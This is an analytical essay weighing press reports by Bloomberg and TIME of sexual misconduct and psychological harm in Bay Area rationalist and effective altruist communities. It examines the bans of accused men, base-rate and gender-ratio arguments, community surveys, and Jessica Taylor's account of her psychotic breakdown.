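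Still, the commenter was unfair to TIME. Huet's version is more vivid but less well supported in print. Alter reported a date, a city and a person who confirmed hearing the story, and Huet printed none of these. Alter also followed the dinner story with a more serious accusation against the same man. Another woman, who had dated him several years earlier, alleged that he once attempted a sexual act on her while she was asleep.

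The new details also make the man look worse without saying much about the community around him. The exception is that people encouraged a 22-year-old to meet him for the sake of her career. That would be a serious charge if they knew how he behaved with young women, but Huet doesn't say who they were or what they knew. (He had probably been barred from CEA's events for years by the time either article appeared.)

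### Why the cases can't be added together

The seven women in TIME and the five accusers in Huet's article amount to between seven and eleven people. Joseph appears in both articles, so there are at most eleven, and all five of Huet's accusers could be among the seven in TIME. Most of the women in TIME are anonymous, as are some in Huet's article, and a woman who gave one reporter her name may have asked the other to withhold it. Identifying the anonymous women would undo the protection they asked for.

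The number of men is even less certain. Two of the men in TIME's article are each accused by two women. The man at the dinner is certainly among the unnamed men in Bloomberg's article, and any of the other men in TIME's could be too. The two articles may also describe the same mediator. fenneko thought the woman in Shen's story was probably the mediator in Alter's article.

A reader can count the same incident twice within the TIME article alone. Near the start, Alter lists some of the allegations without names, including one from a woman who recalled being "groomed" by a powerful man nearly twice her age. Many paragraphs later she tells the story of Joseph's dinner, which is plainly the same incident. The list also includes a student whom a much older effective altruist recruited into his polyamorous relationship. She may or may not be the undergraduate who was invited to dinner after the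 probability questions. In its published reply, CEA's Community Health Team treated the student and the undergraduate as separate cases, and knew of neither.

The two reporters also didn't sample the community independently. Gopalakrishnan wrote on the EA Forum that she was one of the people who had pointed Alter to the story of the mediator. Reporters normally find sources this way, and it may be the only way that works for a subject people are afraid to discuss. But the two articles' similar findings confirm each other less strongly than they would if the reporters had started from unconnected groups of women. Huet added accounts that TIME clearly didn't have, most importantly the case against Dill, where the record includes CFAR's own statements.

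### What women who spoke to TIME said afterwards

Some of Alter's sources joined the public discussion before Huet's article came out. The female co-leader of the San Francisco house wrote on the EA Forum that she was "genuinely happy" with the compassion in most of the comments, because she had feared that effective altruists would bury the issue. Wise had asked in TIME how anyone could tell a problem with the community from one with the Bay Area or with sex in general. The co-leader answered that the problem was a subculture of men who enjoyed exploiting unequal power and swapped tips on how to get away with it. She wanted a written code of conduct, so that people couldn't change the standards with each new allegation, and rules to keep anyone from judging a case that involved their own friends.

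Joseph posted a video about why so much of the coercion happened in the Bay Area. She pointed to its "hacker houses", where founders and engineers live and work together, and compared them to fraternity houses with billions in capital behind them and no human resources department. She said much professional networking took place there, so women who stayed away lost opportunities. When a forum reader asked about psychedelics, she replied that she should have said more about them, because casual use was part of Bay Area tech culture and a woman on psychedelics often can't consent to sex. Huet, by contrast, wrote about the drugs mainly in connection with psychosis and attempts to remake one's own mind.

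Gopalakrishnan thanked the Community Health Team for its case-by-case reply but warned that a lot of context gets lost when people discuss sexual assault in public. She also raised a possible link between the TIME article and the rationalists. She had heard that the effective altruist who brought the mediator into the San Francisco house got the idea from the mediator's work on sexual assault cases at CFAR. She asked whether this was true and, if so, why an organisation with millions in funding relied on someone without formal training. A team member replied that she knew nothing about CFAR's processes and suggested writing to CFAR directly.

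## Had the accused men already been excluded, and did the article leave that out?

Many readers who knew the scene had already heard some of these stories, and their most common objection was that Huet had presented old cases as current ones. CatGoddess, a pseudonymous EA Forum commenter who lived in a group house, wrote that many of the incidents had happened years earlier and that communities had since banned some of the men. CatGoddess added that Huet left most of the incidents undated and wrote as if the men were still in good standing, which was hard to see as an accident. fenneko then made the argument case by case. On LessWrong, a user called ChristianKl thought that two of the stories were about the same man, whom several rationalist groups had banned, and complained that Huet hadn't mentioned the bans.

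If the objection holds, it seriously weakens the article. Huet accuses the men, but she also accuses the people around them of looking away, and a ban would contradict that second accusation.

### Dates and bans in the text

The complaint about dates is partly right. Huet gave no year for any of the six women's accounts, but she did date other events. She wrote that Jessica Taylor, a MIRI employee who had delusions, was hospitalised in 2017, that Brent Dill was accused in 2018, and that there were two suicides, one in 2018 and one in 2021. CatGoddess missed the first of these dates, writing that to their knowledge no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. Taylor was hospitalised about six years before the article came out.

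Not all the undated stories were old, either. TIME places Joseph's dinner in 2018, but Gopalakrishnan wrote in November 2022 about attending EA events for less than a year, so the pressure she described was probably recent. Nobody has published dates for the other four women's stories. A commenter who was in touch with some of the women wrote that many of the claims were "fresh", but didn't say which.

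The complaint about bans also needs splitting up, because the critics knew about only a few of the men.

| Accused man | Exclusion that others reported | Did Huet mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brent Dill | CFAR ban in 2018, LessWrong ban in 2019, bans by other groups | CFAR's ban only |
| Man at the dinner with Joseph | Bans from CEA events and Slate Star Codex meetups, if readers identified him correctly | No |
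| Man whom Pang accuses | A ban by March 2023 | No |
| Researcher whom Joseph dated | None known | No |
| Researcher whom the anonymous woman accuses | None known | No |
| Men at Gopalakrishnan's EA meetups | None known | No |

fenneko was more careful about this than some who repeated the argument. fenneko claimed official bans in "at least two cases", Dill's and that of the man at the dinner, and guessed that some of the others might also have ended in bans. About the researcher whom Joseph reported to the police, fenneko had no idea who he was. fenneko also assumed that the man at the dinner was behind at least one of the five accusations of assault or misconduct, but Huet doesn't connect him with any of them.

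The rebuttal is a poor fit for the man Pang accuses. By her account, the reports that led to his ban came in only a few weeks before she commented on the article. The community had therefore not shut him out years earlier, and Huet may have finished writing before he was banned.

Huet reported that CFAR had apologised, disbanded the committee that cleared Dill and banned him from its events. She put this in parentheses after quoting the committee's praise of him at some length, so a hurried reader could miss it. But she did include the best-documented of the bans, which suggests she wasn't trying to hide them.

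### The Dill case

Dill began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. According to CFAR's long 2019 account of its own mistakes, he befriended staff to raise his social standing and told several of them that he meant to take control of the organisation one day. They mostly took this as an unwanted offer of help. He took part in two workshops and worked or volunteered at three other events. Some staff found him manipulative and kept him away from particular events, but they had no consistent policy, and nobody searched for his past writing online, which might have revealed that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

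The events where Dill helped included a 2017 camp for high school students. He invited a minor attending the camp to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes. It still let him attend other events, which it later called a mistake.

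In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel had three unpaid members, one of them from CFAR's staff. In April it advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed. They relied on the panel's report, which omitted any mention of abuse allegations to protect privacy. CFAR wrote afterwards that its leaders should have noticed something was wrong anyway, since the report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word and read like a press release for him.

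In September 2018, three posts about Dill appeared on the blogging site Medium. Huet counts two accusers, both 19 during the relationships and about half Dill's age. They said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochistic scenes far beyond what they were comfortable with. The panel responded by emailing people in the community a summary of its earlier investigation. Huet quotes this summary, in which the panel called Dill an "ally" and credited him with "heroic responsibility".

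The email had other faults that Huet doesn't mention. As CFAR explained in its first apology, the panel had named the person who complained in January, who had trusted it to be discreet. The panel had also wrongly claimed that the Medium posts contained nothing new to it. Two days after the email, CFAR dissolved the panel and banned Dill from all its activities and spaces. The ban was provisional until a better process could review the case, and CFAR stressed that it was not passing judgement on him. The following year, CFAR called the allegations credible and wrote that it believed Dill had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners".

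Huet's account is accurate but short, and her omissions don't favour one side. She left out that the panel had withheld the allegations from CFAR's leaders in its report, which makes their decision in April look less callous. She also left out that CFAR had come to believe the accusers and that it had let Dill help at a camp for teenagers despite its misgivings about him, both of which would have strengthened her case. Her omissions look more like the result of limited space than an attempt to make the community seem worse than it was.

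The commenter fenneko thought the episode reflected very badly on CFAR's leaders and well on almost everyone else, because it had felt as though the whole community outside CFAR was demanding that Dill go. Another commenter answered that many people who had shown bad judgement kept their positions. Both views have some support. The outcry is good evidence that rationalists in 2018 would not tolerate what they read in those posts. But the panel meant to deal with the complaint had already had it for eight months, and during that time Dill kept attending events, including two of CFAR's after-parties.

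### The ban from LessWrong

LessWrong took longer, announcing its ban on Dill in December 2019, fifteen months after the Medium posts. In the notice, *ialdabaoth is banned* (ialdabaoth was Dill's username), the moderator Vaniver (2019) wrote that Dill was manipulative in ways that would make reasoning on the site worse. The moderators had not investigated the abuse allegations and didn't plan to, and Vaniver said the ban was not a ruling on them.

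To explain the reason, Vaniver imagined a trading fund that receives a proposal for a new financial product from a convicted fraudster. The fund has to check both whether the idea is sound and whether the proposal is a trap that its ordinary checks would miss. Vaniver thought Dill's writing on social dynamics needed the same suspicion, because parts of it seemed designed to make readers easier to exploit. Dill had stopped posting after the allegations, so the moderators had felt no urgency until one of his old essays came up for the site's annual review. They let the essay stay in the review.

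Some users doubted that this was the real reason. One asked whether the moderators would have banned an equally manipulative writer whom nobody suspected of a sex crime. A member of the site's team replied that they probably wouldn't have, and that they probably wouldn't have banned a man accused of sex crimes either if everyone had been fine with the way he argued.

That answer makes the LessWrong ban weak evidence that rationalists act on allegations of abuse, since by the team's account the allegations alone would not have been enough for a ban. The policy is easier to defend for a website than for a party, because people can't physically assault each other online. Vaniver said that groups meeting in person would need different rules, and that several such groups had looked into Dill and most had decided to keep him out. None that Vaniver knew of had published its findings, mainly for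 fear of being sued.

Vaniver knew of no statement in which Dill admitted or denied anything. In May 2026, a pseudonymous writer who works with Dill defended him in *Brent Dill* (Defender, 2026), arguing that he isn't dangerous and that everybody close to the matter accepts his version of events. But Defender doesn't include that version. Defender quotes an acquaintance who found Dill's story consistent over the years, concedes that a few of the claims against him are true without saying which, and leaves the investigating to somebody else. This is a very thin reply to CFAR's findings, but it does show that at least one community was glad to have Dill more than seven years after CFAR's ban.

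### The man at the dinner

Neither Huet nor Alter named the man who had dinner with Joseph. Several forum readers thought they recognised him, but what they wrote about his exclusion depends on their having the right man. CEA's Community Health Team wasn't certain who he was either. Commenting on *EA Sexual Harassment and Abuse* (2023), a forum post about the TIME article, the team wrote that one of the accounts resembled an earlier public accusation against someone who used to be involved with the rationalists. CEA had kept that person out of its events for almost five years, and the team understood that some other EA groups had done the same.

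The team posted this in February 2023, so Huet could have found it before her article came out, and she presumably knew who the man was. A line saying that some organisers had since barred him would hardly have identified him, because CEA had barred other men too. CatGoddess and ChristianKl have a good case here, because without that line readers are likely to assume he was still welcome everywhere.

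The ban is less reassuring given the date of the dinner. CEA imposed it almost five years before February 2023, which means in 2018, the year in which TIME places the dinner. CEA can't have been reacting to Joseph's story, because the team said it had only recently heard it. If the ban came first, somebody encouraged a 22-year-old student to meet a man whom the movement's main conference organiser had already banned. fenneko guessed that most of the people they knew in effective altruism would have begged her not to go, but Joseph evidently didn't know those people.

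Other commenters collected evidence that the exclusion had been inconsistent. Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, had banned the man from the blog's meetups. In 2020 the organiser of an unofficial online meetup for the blog's readers invited him to speak anyway. Someone announced the talk on LessWrong, nobody there objected, and it went ahead. Alexander was not involved. The organiser, who lived in Israel and had little contact with the Bay Area, later published an apology.

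One commenter on the EA Forum described the man as a "missing stair", a term for someone whom insiders know to avoid but newcomers don't. Another replied that the bans had not been quiet, but that the meetup's organiser had no way of hearing about them. The first commenter searched and found two public references: a post objecting to one of the bans, and a list by Alexander that gave the man's first name and an initial. Neither would have helped a newcomer who didn't already know about him.

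Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's two leaders during the Dill case, had warned others about him and spoke against him in early 2019. A year or two before the Bloomberg article, she took this back and publicly apologised for her part in his ostracism, which she now considered unjust and harmful. She wrote that he had been criticising her and many others in both communities, and that their dislike of this had contributed to his exclusion without their admitting it. She had also come to think that communities should share more information with adults rather than protect them by discouraging them from talking to someone. She wanted meetup organisers to let him in, though she said he yelled more than she would like.

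In the passage that commenters quoted, Salamon doesn't discuss any allegation of sexual misconduct, so her apology isn't a finding that he committed none. She was worried about groups that call a critic dangerous in order to stop listening to him, which does happen. But a meetup can turn a man away and still leave everyone free to read his arguments. One commenter defended doing so on the grounds that nobody has a democratic right to take part in a particular subculture.

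The man had also held a minor role in handing out money. An archived web page, which a commenter dated to February 2022, listed him among the people who could recommend small grants for a fund that supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had worked closely with the fund, first dismissed the claim as an invention or a rumour, but apologised when another commenter produced the page. Habryka put the man's starting budget at $200,000 and concluded, from an internal list, that he no longer had the role.

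Habryka wrote that the man had crossed many lines and that he didn't want him in either community. But he still found the man worth talking to, defended the decision to give him a grant budget, and thought the man's recommendations were very unlikely to have put anybody under pressure. He also said he had not heard any allegation of sexual abuse against the man that he found credible. The only evidence he knew of was two Twitter threads by one person, and he thought other claims in those threads were probably false.

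Habryka added that he had not investigated and would like to see any further evidence, so his statement reflects only what he had heard. The Community Health Team may have known more, because it had been in contact with the woman who made the more serious of the two accusations TIME reported against the man at the dinner. It didn't say publicly what it thought of her account.

"Banned from the community" is therefore too strong for either man. Each ban covered one group's spaces, and other groups could act on it only if they heard about it. A member of the Berlin rationalist group made this point in 2019 in a comment under Vaniver's notice. He expected Dill to turn up at other local groups eventually, and wrote that without the links other users had posted in the comments, he would have had no good basis for deciding what to do if Dill came to Berlin.

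### Why recognisable cases may mislead

Jason, a commenter on the EA Forum, explained why completely excluding both men wouldn't mean that the community had probably dealt with the others as well.

A woman is more willing to let a journalist print details that identify a man if the people around her have already taken her side, because she has less to fear from them than a woman who met with disbelief or retaliation. So the cases that readers can recognise will tend to be those that ended in a ban, regardless of how the others ended.

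The effect could be large. Suppose communities handled ten of twenty cases well and ten badly. If readers can recognise eight of the cases that went well but only one that went badly, they will see that eight of the nine cases they recognise ended properly. They would put the success rate at almost 90%, when it is really 50%.

The anonymous woman, who describes retaliation and feared more, fits this pattern. No forum commenter claimed to know what had happened to the researcher she accuses.

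Another commenter replied that women may stay anonymous for other reasons. Some may never have told anyone in the community, so it had no chance to respond. Others may have received support and still want to cite the incident as proof of a problem. Pang's case gives this reply some support. Huet didn't name the man Pang accuses, but CEA's Julia Wise had offered to ban him, so the missing name doesn't show that anyone was protecting him.

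In Jason's argument, the community sides with the accuser first, which makes it safe for her to give details. Dill's case is a harder problem because the order was reversed. In the spring of 2018, he was in much the same position as the unnamed men in Huet's article. Someone had accused him in confidence, CFAR had let him stay, and outsiders did not know. The community turned on him only after his accusers published their stories. If the unnamed men's cases resemble his, the private complaints against them may have gone no better than the January 2018 complaint against him, and nobody has yet written the posts that would change the outcome.

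There is also a bias in the other direction, because a woman who is satisfied with how people treated her complaint has less reason to talk to a reporter. Huet was therefore more likely to hear about failures. Neither the bans that her critics listed nor the retaliation that her sources described shows how a typical complaint turned out.

Jason suggested that the article give each man's standing in the community at the time of the incident and at publication. Huet could perhaps have said, without identifying them, whether the researcher Joseph reported to the police and the one who allegedly abused the anonymous woman still worked in AI safety. Neither she nor her critics provided that information.

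## Can accounts from eight women show how common abuse was?

Huet based her claim that sexual harassment and abuse in this scene "are distressingly common" on interviews with eight women. The phrase could mean that there were many cases, that a large share of the women in the scene were harassed or abused, or that this happened to them more often than to women elsewhere. Eight interviews can support the claim that there were many cases. Huet did not print the total number of women in the scene, which she would have needed to give a share, or similar figures for another group, which she would have needed to make a comparison.

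She may have meant only that there were many cases, since she never gives a rate or compares the scene with anywhere else. But many readers probably took the sentence as a comparison, because a feature about one community suggests that something is unusual there. Most of the argument that followed was about that comparison.

The eight women's accounts count for more than eight answers in a poll would, because the women were observers as well as possible victims. A woman who spent years in group houses will have heard what happened to her friends. But other observers disagreed. Ivy Mazzola, an effective altruist who wrote several long comments on the EA Forum about the article, said that nothing she had experienced in effective altruism suggested it was worse than other communities. She was tired of seeing women's reports of good experiences discounted while old, lurid reports got the publicity.

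### Enough bad cases for an article

A LessWrong user answered Huet's article with a link to *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, a 2015 blog post by Scott Alexander. It starts with stories about cardiologists who did terrible things. Alexander then admits that he has no reason to think cardiologists are worse than anybody else. There are so many of them that anyone who looks will find plenty of bad ones. Likewise, if one in a thousand of China's billion-odd people were a robber, a writer could list a million Chinese robbers without showing that robbery is more common in China than elsewhere.

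On the EA Forum, a commenter called titotal thought people were stretching this argument too far. A list of bad cases doesn't prove that a group is worse than average, or that it isn't. titotal could easily imagine the Catholic Church sending round the same link after the first big articles about abuse by priests. Another commenter, lumpyproletariat, replied that if you would expect the same list in either case, it gives you no evidence at all, and thought the article would have been the same if the behaviour were half or twice as common.

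The same argument can be tested on the Bay Area scene, which is much smaller than China. Suppose the scene had 500 women in a typical year (nobody has counted them) and Huet's sources were describing a period of about ten years. If one woman in a hundred suffered assault or misconduct by a man in the scene each year, there would be 50 cases over that period. If it were one in a thousand, there would be five. A reporter could find five women willing to talk in either case, even though the first rate is ten times the second.

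So lumpyproletariat is mostly right about frequency, but "no evidence" goes slightly too far. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the same ten years would produce half a case on average, and five would be very surprising. If the five accusations are true, a very low rate is unlikely, but they don't show whether the rate was ordinary or high.

titotal also argued that without evidence that rationalists are unusually good at preventing harassment, people should assume they are average, which leaves room for improvement. This fits Huet's wording better than her critics allowed, because an average rate can be distressing. Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, cites a workplace survey from 2024 in which 35% of women reported sexual harassment at some point in their careers. A community that merely matched the rest of society could still deserve the phrase "distressingly common".

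### What the gender ratio does

A commenter called pmk gave a reason to expect more harassment per woman in these communities even if the men were no worse than other men. Suppose 1% of the men in a group of 1,000 people harass women. If 10% of the group are women, 9 of the 900 men are harassers, and there are 100 women. If half are women, 5 of the 500 men are harassers, and there are 500 women. The mostly male group has nine times as many harassers per woman.

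More generally, if *w* is the share of women in the group and *h* the share of men who harass, there are *h*(1 − *w*)/*w* harassers for each woman. If 10% of the group are women, there are nine men for each woman, so the men would have to harass at a ninth of the usual rate for the women to face the usual risk. pmk could think of reasons these men might be worse than average (social clumsiness, a taste for breaking norms) and reasons they might be better (shyness, high moral standards).

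The ninefold figure depends on pmk's unstated assumption that each harasser harms as many women in the lopsided group as in the even one. That won't always be true. A man who makes crude remarks to the women he meets will make more such remarks at a party with 50 women than at one with 10.

Suppose instead that each harasser targets 2% of the women around him. In the lopsided group, 9 men each harass 2 women, which makes 18 incidents per 100 women. In the even group, 5 men each harass 10 women, which makes 50 incidents among 500 women, or 10 per 100. The lopsided group's rate is still higher, but only by a factor of 1.8, because it has 900 men instead of 500.

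The table gives the risk per woman under both assumptions, with the risk in the even group set to 1.

| Women in a group of 1,000 | Harassers, if 1% of men harass | Risk if each harms the same number of women | Risk if each harms the same share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 333 | about 7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |

The true figure is probably between the two and depends on the kind of harm. The ninefold figure may be closer for abusive relationships, since each one takes up much of a man's time however many other women he knows. For remarks at parties, 1.8 is probably closer. Both estimates also assume that the men harass only women in their own group. Where women are scarce, men have more reason to date outside the group, and some of the harm would then fall on women who never belonged to it.

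Mazzola objected that pmk had lumped two communities together. She wrote that effective altruism had about one woman for every two men, roughly the ratio at her climbing gym, and that she didn't expect to find egregious misconduct hidden there. She estimated that the rationalists had, at best, one woman for every nine men. At that ratio, even if rationalist men committed a third as much misconduct as other men, each woman would still face three times the usual rate. Her arithmetic is correct if pmk's assumption holds.

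Her figure for the rationalists seems plausible. Alexander used a 2018 survey to analyse harassment among his blog's readers, and his sample had 5,623 men and 369 women, or about 15 men for every woman. But people who fill in a blog's survey may differ a lot from people who go to parties in Berkeley, and nobody seems to have counted the men and women at those parties.

Mazzola also worried that silent readers of the forum would mistake this sort of conjecture for a finding. Her worry was reasonable, since pmk made up the 1% figure and the calculation uses no data on harassment. The calculation is still useful because it shows that women in a scene can face a higher risk even if the men in it behave no worse than men elsewhere. People in the debate kept treating higher risk and worse behavior as the same claim.

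### The cases nobody hears about

The main argument on the other side was that much abuse goes unreported. Jason, the EA Forum commenter who warned against generalising from recognisable cases, wrote that few survivors of sexual assault report it to any authority, so nobody should assume that TIME and Bloomberg had found even a sizable fraction of them. Some survivors tell no one, or only a therapist. Reporters might find others by investigating further, but that is expensive, which Jason thought also explained why articles contain so many cases that insiders already know. A woman whom a reporter does find may still refuse to talk because she doesn't want to relive the episode, see strangers dissect it on a forum, or damage a cause she still believes in.

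Jason compared this with drink driving, where the police catch very few of the trips. A first arrest may follow a single bad decision, but a driver arrested three times is extremely likely to drive drunk often. Jason had no good estimate of the true number of cases. Another commenter guessed that there were 10 to 50 more bad stories and 1 to 10 more really bad ones, but gave no basis for the numbers.

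Under-reporting is a good reason to think there were more cases than Huet found. It doesn't show that the scene was worse than other places, because women under-report everywhere. If women in two communities report the same share of incidents, however small, the number of reports gives a fair comparison. But if they report 10% of incidents in one community and 5% in the other, equal numbers of reports would mean twice as many incidents in the second.

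The answer depends on whether women in these circles reported less than women elsewhere. There are reasons to think they did. Work and social life overlapped, most of the parties had no complaints procedure, and Huet's sources described retaliation. A commenter called lilly on Young's post added that, fear aside, it was often unclear which behaviour broke the rules, because effective altruism is both a profession and a social circle. lilly had received unwelcome flirtation at more than half of about ten EA conferences and reported none of it, partly because the men were usually better established in the movement and lilly assumed they knew what it allowed.

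Some evidence also points the other way. LeahC, who works in Washington, wrote under the same post that dealing gracefully with groping by tipsy old men at work events was practically part of the job there. Something similar once happened to LeahC at an AI policy event with links to effective altruism, and the organisers were far more helpful than LeahC would have expected in industry. People also report more when they expect help. Young recalls that Durham University spent several years at or near the top of the British rankings for reported sexual assaults because it had made them easier to report.

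Surveys can also miss women who have left. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that women who had suffered harassment had left the movement and that rumours kept others from joining, so comparisons with an ordinary "baseline" started from a distorted group. Suppose 100 women join and 20 of them are harassed. If half of those 20 leave, but only a tenth of the other 80 do, 82 women remain, 10 of whom were harassed. A survey of the remaining women would find a rate of 12%, although 20% of those who joined were harassed. These departures also leave fewer women among the same number of men, which on pmk's reasoning raises the risk for those who stay.

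Journalism probably has the opposite bias. Several of Huet's sources had already left the community, so her method would tend to find people whom a survey of current members misses. A good estimate would need to include both current and former members.

### Surveys before and after the article

The closest thing to a survey of the rationalists is one Alexander ran in 2018. When he later reported the results on the EA Forum, he limited them for simplicity to harassment of women by men and left out transgender respondents.

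| Question | Identified as EA | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Women: ever harassed at work | 18% of 99 | 20% of 270 |
| Women: ever harassed outside work | 57% of 99 | 61% of 270 |
| Men: admit harassing someone at work | 2.1% of 683 | 2.9% of 4,940 |
| Men: admit harassing someone outside work | 16.2% of 683 | 16.5% of 4,940 |

All four differences favour the effective altruists, but none is statistically significant. With so few women, the two-point gap at work has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true gap could be anywhere from eleven points in effective altruism's favour to seven points against it.

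The survey also asked about harassment over a woman's whole life, most of which an effective altruist spends outside effective altruism. Alexander tried to reduce this problem by looking only at California, where members were more likely to work and socialise with one another. There the result reversed, and EA women were more likely than other women to report harassment on many measures. They were also younger, more often bisexual and more often polyamorous. Adjusting for sexuality and polyamory didn't remove the gap, and he didn't try to adjust for age. He gave no percentages for California and warned that the samples were very small. He concluded that he wasn't sure the survey showed anything either way, which seems right.

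These figures are also of limited use for judging Huet's article because everyone surveyed read Alexander's blog, including the women who weren't effective altruists. At best, the survey compares effective altruists with other readers of rationalist writing. It can't show whether women were worse off among rationalists than elsewhere.

CEA began looking into women's experiences before either magazine article came out. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans*, Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023) announced a project that had started in December 2022, after what they called a couple of very sad posts by women on the EA Forum. They planned to combine the movement's regular survey with feedback from events and complaints to CEA. A forum user had already proposed a survey of women, and CEA's team took it over. The user wanted to know whether women had more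 or fewer bad experiences with sexual and romantic advances in EA settings than in similar settings elsewhere, which is almost exactly what a reader of Huet's article would want to know.

The team then held about 40 interviews and analysed survey data. It wrote a long internal document and shared recommendations with some EA organisations and groups. A team member later apologised on the forum for the lack of a public version, which she said was for bureaucratic reasons. In May 2026 Young looked for published results and found none.

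CEA also asked Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, to run a survey on harassment. *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) launched it that December as the EA Climate and Harassment Survey, which was offered to people as they finished a general survey about the community. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, published by Moss and colleagues three months later, reported the general survey's findings on satisfaction with the movement, reasons for dissatisfaction and a perceived lack of leadership, but gave no rates of harassment. The harassment survey's results do not appear to be public. If they are published, they will describe people who were still involved enough to answer a survey about effective altruism, and will leave out many of the women who had left.

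None of this work measures how often women in the Bay Area's rationalist circles suffered harassment or abuse. CEA and Rethink Priorities studied effective altruism, and Alexander's figures for California cover women's experiences in every part of their lives.

### Complaints compared with universities

Without survey results, Young tried to compare complaints. CEA's Community Health Team had described 19 cases it handled in 2021. Young judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct, and divided these by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 effective altruists to get a rate of 0.03% to 0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT publish the number of complaints they receive under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. Their rate was 0.6% to 2% a year for complaints and 0.09% to 0.17% for formal investigations. Young concluded that the evidence did not support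 the belief that effective altruism is unusually bad.

Critics disputed both the number of complaints and the number of people in Young's comparison. Liv Gorton pointed out that many university employees have to pass on any report of harassment they hear, so one office receives the complaints. Effective altruism consists of many separate organisations, and CEA may never hear about a complaint made at one of them about a man at another. Universities also count people who share a campus, while many effective altruists only read things online and give to charity, so they have little chance to harass anybody or be harassed. Both errors make the movement look better than it is, and Gorton thought Young's figure was reasonable only as a lower bound. lilly objected that the institutions define harassment differently, and compared this to ranking countries by poverty when each sets its own poverty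 line.

Young invited the critics to supply better numbers and replied that the movement's rate was still 20 to 50 times lower than that of top American universities. By Young's account, another critic thought the figure for the movement was 2 to 20 times too low. Doubling the estimate of 0.03% to 0.13% would still leave the movement well below the universities, but multiplying it by 20 gives 0.6% to 2.6%, which would eliminate the movement's advantage.

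An average over the whole movement could also hide a higher rate of harassment in one part of it. Ian Turner suggested under the post that AI circles or the Bay Area might have more harassment than the rest, and that nobody would write in to report how little there was among, say, animal welfare advocates. Young agreed that this was possible and worth investigating. Using an average is a serious limitation here because Huet was writing about that part of the movement.

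Some commenters compared EA with other settings they had known. Their comparisons have one advantage over Young's, because the same person applies the same standard to both places. A commenter called lilly, who had experienced unwelcome flirtation at more than half of those EA conferences, recalled none at about twenty other professional conferences. A woman who posts as pete wrote that male-dominated EA spaces had been much better for her than male-dominated ones elsewhere. Forty such comparisons would be better evidence than Young's chart, but a couple from people who chose to comment can't settle anything.

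Others doubted that the comparison was worth making. Fran, who organises events, replied to Young that if 10% of people at a typical event suffered harassment, she would certainly want to know whether the figure at hers was 40% or 0.2%. If it was 8%, she would mention the usual rate in a sentence and spend the rest of her time on what was going wrong. She also found it strange that a movement that asks people to give far more than average would turn to averages on this subject. *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026), published three months before her reply, describes how she experienced harassment while working at CEA.

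An anonymous woman who had been in the movement for years answered that the comparison affects how wary people should be, because it makes no sense to treat effective altruism with special suspicion if it is safer than the places where women would otherwise spend their time. Another commenter wanted to know whether to warn women against taking jobs in it. Fran's view makes sense for somebody running an event, who can make it safer without knowing how it compares with others. But a woman deciding whether to move to Berkeley for work needs the comparison, and so did anyone who read Huet's sentence as a warning about this scene in particular.

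In 2023, Jason suggested that a credible answer could come from an outside firm with no stake in the result, which would collect the accounts and let survivors name the men in confidence. The firm could then determine whether five women were accusing five different men or the same one, and could apply the same definition of membership to the accused men as to the whole community. Mazzola doubted that outsiders would understand the culture well enough to ask the right questions, and preferred Rethink Priorities. Either approach is possible for effective altruism, because CEA has attendance lists for its conferences and a record of the people it has banned. The group houses and private parties in Huet's article had no such records.

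## What did it say about psychosis, suicide and psychedelic drugs?

Huet's account of mental breakdowns centres on Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. It is easier to check than most of Huet's accounts of misconduct, because Taylor had already written at length about her own breakdown. Huet wrote that Taylor spent three weeks in hospital in 2017, believing that she was "intrinsically evil" and had used demonic powers to destroy much of the world. Taylor's job had sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering an AI might inflict on people. She said that she and a small team believed "we might make God", but that they might also get it wrong and destroy everything. Huet wrote that Taylor had taken psychedelics for therapeutic reasons, and that she also attributed the delusions to a job that blurred nightmare scenarios with real life.

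Huet reported that several people around Taylor had similar episodes of psychosis, or losing touch with reality, and that one person died by suicide in 2018 and another in 2021. She connected the episodes and deaths with the habits of some rationalists who gathered around employees of MIRI and CFAR. They lived together, called outsiders "normies" or "NPCs" (the background characters in a video game), and "debugged" each other at parties, which she described as a confrontational style of questioning meant to produce more rational thoughts. Sometimes they also took psychedelics and tried "jailbreaking" their minds, hoping to crack open their consciousness and become more influential, or "agentic".

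Much of this comes from two LessWrong posts by Taylor, which Huet quotes as if they were one. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) appeared in October 2021, and *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) appeared that December. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.) The table compares the article with the posts.

| Subject | Bloomberg article | Taylor's posts |
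|---|---|---|
| Her job | "MIRI employee" | Left MIRI in June 2017, three to four months before the breakdown |
| Treatment | Three weeks in hospital | One to two weeks in hospital, then two in a halfway house |
| AI torture scenarios | "Imagining" them was sometimes part of the job | "Thinking about" them was part of the job |
| Psychedelics | Taken for therapeutic reasons | Taken to fix several deep mental problems at once, which proved "overly ambitious" |
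| Lost sleep | Not mentioned | Three nights before the first hallucinations |
| Second suicide | 2021 | 2020 |

None of these differences is large, but a reader of the article would probably think, wrongly, that Taylor broke down while working at MIRI.

### What Taylor blamed

In the autumn of 2017, Taylor had a psychedelic trip in Berkeley and lost a night's sleep. She went to a family gathering the next day, lost two more nights and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week while she grew more anxious and confused. At one point she became catatonic because she was afraid that moving would hurt the people around her. Her parents eventually took her to an emergency room, and from there she went to a psychiatric hospital. Months of severe depression followed, and four years later she had not fully recovered.

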